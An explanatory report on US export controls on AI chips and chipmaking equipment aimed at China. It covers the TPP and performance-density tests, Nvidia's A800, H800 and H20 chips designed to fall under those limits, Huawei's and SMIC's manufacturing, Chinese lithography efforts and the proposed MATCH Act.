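# US–China competition over AI chips and researchers: export controls, espionage and the effect on AI safety

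## How AI chips are made and how export controls reach them

AI chips are processors that perform the huge number of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. American companies design most of these chips, and one company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. Since October 2022, the United States has used its export law to keep the most powerful chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. Chinese companies have responded by building substitutes, renting chips in other countries and training good models on less hardware. Beijing has restricted exports of minerals that American industry needs, and US prosecutors have brought cases over smuggled chips and stolen trade secrets.

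Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in its *AI chips* databases that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure includes the chips that China makes itself.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs AI chips but owns no chip factory. To design the H100, released in 2022, its engineers used specialised software to lay out some 80 billion transistors, producing a set of files. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees. The time and staff required keep the number of designers small, and a customer who leaves Nvidia also has to rework a good deal of software. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026),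 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by late 2025 and supplied over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came second, mostly with chips for its own data centres. Huawei, China's main designer, had roughly 6% of the chips in 2025.

To turn the files into silicon, a factory needs lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern with light. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. One of them weighs 165 tons. Nikon and Canon sell older kinds of lithography equipment but never brought an EUV model to market. (Deep ultraviolet machines, the previous generation, can reach some of the same feature sizes with several exposures in place of one.)

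ASML's customers include TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC prints many copies of a chip on a wafer, a 300-millimetre disc of very pure silicon, and then cuts them apart. A speck or a slight misalignment ruins a chip, so a foundry's profits depend heavily on yield, the share of chips that work. Yield improves with practice, so the foundry with the most orders improves its yield fastest, which wins it more orders and pays for its next plant. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC took 75% of the revenue of the world's contract chipmakers, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). Samsung had 6% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5%.

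That 75% covers chips of every sort, including phone processors. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, expected TSMC to have 44% this year, a lower figure because it uses a much wider definition of the industry that also counts manufacturers that produce their own designs. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is higher than 75%, since nearly all of them pass through it, whoever the designer is. Owning EUV machines is evidently not enough to win advanced orders, since Samsung can buy them too and Counterpoint Research still names yield on its newest process as the obstacle.

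Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor, a processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data. HBM is the most expensive part of the finished product, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the world could make. Three companies supply it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. HBM stacks are made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and the same three companies dominate that market too. China's CXMT has reached 10% of the DRAM market, up from 4% a year earlier, but is not listed among the HBM suppliers.

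The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which mounts them and the processor on a common base so that data can move between them quickly. This packaging step, which TSMC calls CoWoS, was once minor but is now a bottleneck of its own. Zeng reports a TSMC target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, compared with 165,000 for its 3-nanometre manufacturing process.

After packaging, server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Foxconn put several AI chips in a box with ordinary processors, storage and network cards. Data-centre operators then rack thousands of these boxes and supply the power and cooling. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer as of March 2025, held $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. The largest sites have grown well past that since. This stage matters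 to export-control officials because a great many companies buy, assemble and resell the servers, while only a handful make the chips inside them.

### What compute buys, and how to count it

Compute is the usual word for processing power. Training a model means running enormous amounts of text and other data through it in batches and, after each batch, slightly adjusting the billions of numbers (the weights) that make up the model. Each adjustment requires many arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so one chip would take about 160 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 chips would take about six days. Real training runs take longer because chips operate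 well below their peak speed. A developer with a tenth as many chips has to train for ten times as long or train a smaller model.

Running the finished model also takes compute. Each word of an answer requires another pass through the weights, so a company's stock of chips limits how many users it can serve and how many software agents it can run at once. The same chips also have to run its researchers' experiments. Epoch AI found that chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown.

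Chips differ so much in speed that counting them by the piece says little. Analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) instead:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

The A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, performs 624 trillion such operations a second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one A100 counts as 0.315 H100e. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* therefore counts 147,645 A100s from early 2022 as 46,554 H100e. Newer chips can count as more than one H100e each. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, equivalent to 2 million H100e. The world total passed 15 million H100e in January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and the capacity that chipmakers add each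 quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

The unit measures only arithmetic, but memory speed often matters more when a model is answering questions. Epoch AI introduced a separate index for this in November 2026 and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The difference matters particularly for China. Nvidia's H20, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with fewer cores, kept fast memory, so its H100e figure understates how well it runs models.

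### When a sale needs a licence

Chips are better suited to regulation than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons from the literature, none of which applies to a clever training method: large-scale computing is detectable, because it needs big buildings and a lot of power; excludable, because a government can deny someone a chip; and quantifiable, because operations per second are a workable stand-in for capability.

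The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes this statute and several others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules. Most exports don't need a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular transaction. When a licence is required, the rules also state whether BIS will review the application with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial. BIS has said that it can still approve applications under a presumption of denial.

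An administration can therefore loosen or tighten a control without changing the list of controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review policy but not the list. It followed the president's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) discusses that arrangement.

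Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled good a number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The limits are based on total processing performance (peak speed times the bit length of the numbers) and performance density (total processing performance per square millimetre of chip).

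The export rules sort destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. China here includes Hong Kong, but Macau is outside the group and the chip rules name it separately, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Friendly countries can also face destination controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with an American parent can avoid the requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

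**End user.** The Entity List names foreign organisations that, in the US government's view, act or may act against American security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods. Huawei and SMIC are both on the list. Because the list works by name, it can miss new companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, a phone business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list the new company, and Honor went back to buying American technology. BIS applies a broader test to advanced chips. Sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau need a licence wherever the chips are going, which includes sales to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai.

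Some controls depend on a product's end use. A part that needs no licence for a phone may need one for a supercomputer in China. Since November 2026, a chip may also need a licence if it will go into a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

Many of these rules apply only where the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden recipient or purpose. Sellers may not ignore warning signs, but a seller who was deceived despite checking is in a much better position than one who never checked. Ansari sees a larger gap in that the controls assume someone can verify a chip's location and use after the sale but provide no means of doing so.

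BIS has also begun to require licences for AI models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

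### How US law reaches a sale between two foreign companies

The foreign direct product rule lets the US government stop a chip sale even when the buyer and seller are both foreign and the chips never enter the United States. For example, it can stop a foundry in Taiwan from selling chips to a design firm in Shenzhen.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* can bring a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction in two ways. The item may be the immediate product of specified American technology or software, or it may be made in a plant where a major component is itself the product of such technology. A "major component" is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Practically every advanced chip meets at least one of these conditions, because advanced chip plants everywhere rely on American machines and designers everywhere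 rely on American software.

A second condition, about the recipient or the destination, narrows the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote one version in May 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign foundries. It applies when the seller knows that a specially marked company on the Entity List is the buyer, a middleman or the final user, or that the item will go into something the company makes or orders. It covers even unfinished wafers. The version for advanced computing dates from October 2022 and depends on the chip's performance. It originally covered mainly goods bound for China or Macau, but it now applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept that scope. In December 2024 BIS added versions aimed at China's ability to manufacture advanced chips.

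An item that meets both conditions is treated like an American export, so whether the seller needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its user and its use. A foundry in Taiwan has a strong reason to comply, because BIS could put it on the Entity List and cut it off from the American equipment its plants depend on. But to comply, the foundry has to know who its customer is. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei got its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC by ordering through other design firms.

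The United States negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, the other main suppliers of chipmaking equipment, to align their export controls with its own. Its December 2024 rules exempted countries with matching policies.

### Washington's reasons and Beijing's objection

The US government's main argument for export controls is military. BIS says in its November 2026 rule that advanced models can help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and can support cyber-espionage, sabotage and disinformation. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used AI, because an executive order changed the official term.) Officials add that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" directs commercial technology to the armed forces, so selling to a civilian company gives little assurance that the military won't benefit. According to the Congressional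 Research Service, a second aim is to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and slow China's progress towards a self-sufficient chip industry. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also commits the government to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commerce, an aim in some tension with the other two.

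China's government rejects the security argument. In December 2022 it opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization over the October controls, and its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls to protect American industry and disrupting supply chains that other countries rely on. Beijing's antitrust conditions for foreign chip companies include treating Chinese customers like any others, and it has reportedly pressed for looser controls on HBM. It has also retaliated with its own export controls on gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets. American supporters of the restrictions reply that China set out to build a world-leading chip industry in 2014, years before they were imposed, and would be trying to replace foreign suppliers even without the controls.

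### Main measures, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2023 | BIS extends the October 2022 controls to Macau | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the performance limits to catch chips made to fall just below them | Congressional Research Service |
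| October 2024 | BIS opens its programme for pre-approved buyers to data centres worldwide | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | BIS controls HBM, widens the foreign direct product rule and lists 140 more entities | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Congressional Research Service |
| March 2025 | BIS adds 42 Chinese entities to the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
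| April 2025 | The United States extends its controls to Nvidia's H20 | Epoch AI |
| May 2025 | BIS announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and warns against using Huawei's Ascend chips | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2025 | BIS lifts its licence requirement for chip-design software | Congressional Research Service |
| August 2025 | BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, with 15% of proceeds for the government | Congressional Research Service |
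| September 2025 | BIS lists 23 more Chinese entities and revokes standing permissions for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2026 | BIS revises its licence review policy for advanced chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department requires licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Woodward and Rogoyski |
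| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 2026 | BIS adds licence requirements for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |

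## The 2022 and 2023 performance limits on chips sold to China

The United States first limited AI chip sales to China in October 2022, setting one limit on processing power and another on the speed of a chip's connections to other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia kept the processing power of its best chips, slowed their connections and went on selling them in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the limit on connections and added one on processing power per square millimetre. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just under the new limits. Because the limits didn't cover memory, the H20 was good at running models, though it was weak at training them.

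### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 of the control list. A chip fell under it if both of these held:

1. Its transfer rate to and from other chips, leaving out memory, was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, adding up all its connections in both directions.
2. Its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was 4,800 or more.

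A chip reaches 4,800 by doing 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Multiplying the number of operations by the bit length makes the two comparable, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long.

Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992 when the 624 is multiplied by the 8-bit length, and its link to other chips runs at exactly 600 GB/s. BIS doesn't say how it chose its thresholds, but it looks very much as if officials took the A100 as the weakest chip they wanted to block.

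The limit on connection speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. A chip with a slow link spends part of its time waiting for the others. According to Fortune (2023), the White House set the limit because chips with fast links are especially suited to being networked in data centres and supercomputers. The weakness was that the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a chip with any amount of processing power needed no licence if its connections stayed below 600 GB/s.

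### The A800 and H800

In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that an initial government restriction put about $400 million of quarterly sales in China at risk. It responded with the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip link slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s. Nvidia told Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune, that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a limit that customers could remove with software would not have exempted the chip.

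The H800 was the same idea applied to the H100. *FlexLink* (2025), a paper on moving data between chips, lists the H100's main link at 900 GB/s and the H800's at 400 GB/s. The rule added up all of a chip's connections, so the H800's ordinary link to the rest of the server adds another 128 GB/s. The total is 528 GB/s, which is under the limit of 600.

The slower link was almost the only change from the H100. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed with 64-bit numbers, which are used in scientific simulation but are of little use to AI developers. In the arithmetic used for AI, the H800 matched the H100 and had more than three times the 2022 threshold for processing power.

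The H800's slow link affected only traffic between chips inside the same server. The network cards that connect servers were as fast with the H800 as with the H100. Programmers could also recover some of the lost speed. The software in *FlexLink* increases bandwidth by 27% by sending part of the traffic over the server's other connections, which would otherwise sit partly idle. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on H800s with software written to work around the slow link.

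When it announced the 2023 revision, BIS similarly said it had learned that some chips the 2022 limits did not restrict offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090. As JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* notes, the new version no longer looks at connection speed. (One of BIS's replies to public comments speaks of keeping that condition, but it does not appear in the revised entry.) The first of the two quantities that now count is total processing performance, or TPP:

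TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the matrix arithmetic inside an AI model consists of these operations. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their datasheets. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet speed by the bit length. If the chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The formula excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

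The second quantity is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes. A designer therefore can't lower the density by packaging an advanced die with a large die made with an older process.

BIS added a density limit so that buyers could not get the same power from a larger number of small chips. A quarter of an H100, sold as a separate chip, would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the 4,800 limit, and four such chips would do the work of one H100. But each one's density would be the same as the full H100's, which is far above the density limit.

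The limits divide chips into two tiers. BIS reviews applications to sell the more powerful chips to China with a presumption of denial. For chips in the lower tier, a seller can notify BIS and ship if the government doesn't object within 25 days.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
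| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notification |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notification |

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. If it is 4,800 or more, exporters can use the notification route.

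Together, the limits mean that the TPP a data-centre chip can have without falling into either tier depends on its area. Up to 500 square millimetres, the maximum is just under 1,600. From 500 to 750, it rises with the area, because the density has to stay below 3.2. From 750 to 1,500, it is flat at just under 2,400. A chip would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of advanced silicon, nearly two H100 dies, to go higher.

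The performance density limits don't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. A chip with about 82 square millimetres of silicon as good as the H100's would stay below that threshold, so the small-chip workaround still exists in principle. A buyer would need to link ten such chips together to match one H100.

### The sums for the H100 and H20

The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its die measures 814 square millimetres.

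TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824

Performance density = 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The 8-bit speed gives almost the same TPP (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The chip's TPP and performance density are each about 3.3 times their upper limits of 4,800 and 5.92.

The H20 uses the same die, with a 16-bit speed of about 148 trillion operations a second.

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

For a die of this size, the limit on total processing performance is 2,400, and the H20 is 1.3% below it. Its performance density is slightly further below the limit, at 2.9 against 3.2. Nvidia reached these figures by disabling cores, which still count as die area and so help keep the density down.

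| Chip | TPP | Main link, GB/s | Caught by the 2022 test? | Caught by the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 has the H100's full 900 GB/s link. Once BIS had stopped measuring connections, Nvidia had no reason to slow them.

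### What TPP leaves out

Like the H100-equivalent, TPP counts only arithmetic and ignores memory speed, so it too understates how well the H20 runs models.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte. To produce the next word of an answer, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and do about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, according to the hardware comparison in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), so the reading takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds at the H100's 8-bit speed and would take 0.47 milliseconds at the H20's. At either speed, the chip spends nearly all its time reading from memory, so a user would hardly notice the difference.

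The H20 was a poor chip for training but did much better at running models, thanks to its fast memory. In training, a chip processes thousands of words each time it reads the model's weights, so its arithmetic speed determines how fast training runs, and it takes 6.7 H20s to do the arithmetic of one H100. A developer who bought that many would also have to house, power and connect them.

The example somewhat overstates the H20's performance. Companies serve many users at once, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. If both chips had the H100's memory speed, arithmetic would start to take longer than reading memory at about 44 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 300 on the H100. The H20's limits would therefore affect a company with heavy traffic well before one with few users. Processing a long document before answering is also mostly arithmetic, so the H20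 would be slower at that too.

The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory didn't close the gap because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, they don't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, as it is in the H20. Nvidia's newer chips have since moved well ahead of the H20 in memory bandwidth also, with 8 terabytes a second for the B300 and 22 for the Rubin generation.

### How far the limits hold China behind

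Del Sozzo and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured the gap between the chips that American companies can buy and those that Nvidia can sell to China. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips, from the first ones in the mid-2000s to the B300 of 2025, using Nvidia's documents where possible and online hardware databases otherwise. They fitted an exponential curve to each property, such as 16-bit speed or memory size, to calculate how long it took to double. They then applied the tests in the export rules to every chip and compared the highest TPP among the chips that passed with the highest among those on sale in the United States.

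The chips' speed with 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. None of the chips released before 2019 would have needed a licence under any version of the rules, but most of those released since 2020 would under at least one version.

| Version of the rules | Best Nvidia chip allowed | TPP gap to the B300 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | 3.54 times |
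| January 2025, with the TPP and density limits of October 2023 | H20 | 23.6 times |
| After the decision of December 2025 to allow the H200 | H200 | 3.54 times |

The first and last gaps are equal because the H800 and H200 have the same TPP as the H100. The differences in TPP per dollar are smaller because the B300 also costs much more. The B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200.

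The 3.54 figure for the 2022 rule arises because Nvidia stopped making chips to fit that rule once BIS had replaced it. The rule set no ceiling on processing power, so if it had stayed in force, Nvidia could presumably have sold China a B300 with a slower link, and the gap in TPP would have been zero.

The figure of 23.6 is also at the high end, because TPP uses a chip's best result at any bit length and the B300 is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers. It does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 56,000. With 8-bit numbers it does 4,500 trillion, which would give a TPP of 36,000 and make the B300 about 15 times as powerful as the H20 and 2.3 times as powerful as the H200. A developer who trains with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers would see these smaller gaps.

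All the figures are theoretical peaks, which chips can't sustain for long. They are also for single chips, so they don't show China's total computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that the controls work and that no company outside American control makes a comparable chip. They doubt that any gap of this kind will last, and cite Britain's complete failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad during the industrial revolution.

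### The dispute over fixed limits

Most of the comments on 3A090 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received after the 2022 rule asked for more precision. One commenter warned that companies unable to follow a complicated rule would turn down lawful sales to be safe. Another complained that the industry has no agreed definition of an "operation", so two engineers could count the same chip differently. The 2022 rule also used the bit length of the longest input or output, although chips often multiply short numbers and return a longer result. Read literally, the rule would have counted an operation on 8-bit inputs with a 32-bit result four times as much as the inputs alone suggest. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and responded with the TPP formula, which uses only the bit length of the inputs.

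A drawback of publishing a performance limit is that chipmakers can design products to just meet it, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. The 2022 rule failed to stop the H800, which complied with it but was nearly as good for training as the banned H100. The H20 is even closer to its limit, but it has only 15% of the H100's processing power, so the 2023 limits did roughly what BIS wanted for training. Designing to a limit does the most harm when the limit measures the wrong thing, as both rules partly did.

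A fixed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. At the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, it falls to a quarter of its original level, relative to the best chips, in just under three years. This suits the policy described by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who had said that the United States would no longer try to stay just a couple of generations ahead and would seek "as large a lead as possible". The gap grows without any change to the limit. If the government wanted to keep China a fixed distance behind instead, officials would have to raise the limit every year or two.

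A fixed performance limit also eventually covers ordinary products as chips improve. BIS therefore exempted most chips made for uses outside data centres, and asked the public how to refine the exemption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the general concern that performance limits become outdated by saying that it reviews its controls regularly and that parameters "over time may need to be reevaluated". Regular review is sensible, but it removes some of the certainty that exporters wanted from a numerical limit. The A800 and H800 were exempt from the licence requirement for about a year. In April 2025 the government extended its controls to the H20, whose specifications had not changed. Some companies asked for longer notice before new rules take effect, and BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

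A limit on each chip doesn't cap how many chips a customer can buy. BIS has since used TPP to limit totals as well. Its November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad sets a limit of 12 million total TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

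## Huawei's AI chips and the controls on chipmaking machines

The limits on total processing performance apply only to chips that foreign companies sell to China. To limit the chips that Chinese companies make at home, the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, the memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei is the main target. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, which together would have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships that year.

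Controls on machines take longer to work than controls on chips. An AI chip is out of date within a few years, but a lithography machine can last well over a decade, so China can keep using the machines it imported before a ban. Those machines need spare parts and maintenance, which governments can also restrict. The United States needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate, because the most important machines come from their countries.

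### The Dutch and Japanese controls

Under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling an EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2019, and export controls have kept such machines out of China since, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The October 2022 rules restricted exports of American tools for other steps, such as etching and depositing thin films. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September 2023 for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

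Chinese plants can still buy one older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, with Dutch permission. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that this generation of machine can make 7-nanometre-class chips. It is slower and less precise than newer models, but a plant with state support can tolerate those drawbacks.

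Delays have also weakened the controls. Washington usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules and expects their governments to adopt matching ones. Patel and colleagues found that the matching rules often came six months later or never, and that Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of equipment. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion of it in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. China as a whole spent a record $49.5 billion that year.

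### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

"7-nanometre" names a generation of manufacturing and doesn't measure any part of the chip. The closest wires in such a chip are about 40 nanometres apart, centre to centre. An immersion DUV machine uses 193-nanometre light and can't print lines less than about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. An EUV machine can print the finer pattern in one exposure because its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

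SMIC gets round this with multipatterning. It splits a dense pattern between two or more masks, prints and etches one set of lines, and prints the next set in the gaps. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, and SMIC has pushed the method further. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips.

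A plant that prints a layer in three passes instead of one needs three times as much lithography capacity for that layer. Each extra pass also adds a chance of failure, because the new lines have to fall within a few nanometres of their intended place. If a chip needed 30 extra passes and each one left 99% of the chips intact, about 74% would survive all 30.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported 7-nanometre yields of below 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend chips, while TSMC needs about three for similar processes (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). A slow production line ties up money and slows learning, because engineers wait longer to see whether a change has worked.

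### China's own lithography machines

The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna, which took over the engineering teams of two earlier Chinese lithography firms, has started making immersion DUV machines, though very few of them. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) quotes a source who calls this mass production. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts output at about five machines in 2026, with 20 planned for 2027, compared with the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML delivers in a typical year. The first ones are going to Chinese plants for testing. They can reportedly reach 7 nanometres with multipatterning, but nobody has published their speed or accuracy. Many of their parts come from Japan, and delays by suppliers there have held back output.

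EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet printed a wafer. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Its output was 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts. Each wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a source with a fortieth of the power would expose very roughly a fortieth as many wafers in the same time. Experts told Jo (2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*) that such announcements serve partly to press Washington to lift restrictions and partly to attract funding.

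AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China could produce chips at scale with its own lithography machines. One method starts from the date China began development and adds the number of years the industry took to get from the first development work to large-scale production. The other matches China's best current machine to a past ASML machine and adds the years the industry took from that point. The Shenzhen prototype resembles ASML demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008, and TSMC first used EUV for 5-nanometre production 12 to 14 years later, in 2020, so this method gives 2037 to 2039. Together, the two methods give estimates of 2037 to 2044 for large-scale Chinese EUV production and 2032 to 2038 for 7-nanometre production with Chinese DUV machines.

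These are only starting points, because they are based on one company. China might be faster because it knows which approach worked, can take imported machines apart, has hired former ASML engineers and will have AI systems to help with the research. It might be slower because its optics and materials suppliers are weaker than ASML's were. The forecast is most useful as a warning that a working prototype can come many years before commercial production. ASML had working EUV prototypes for more than a decade before anyone made chips commercially with EUV.

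### The MATCH Act

Every advanced chip that China makes still depends on ASML machines already installed there. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would also ban servicing the machines they already own. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refused, the United States could apply its own controls to their companies' products.

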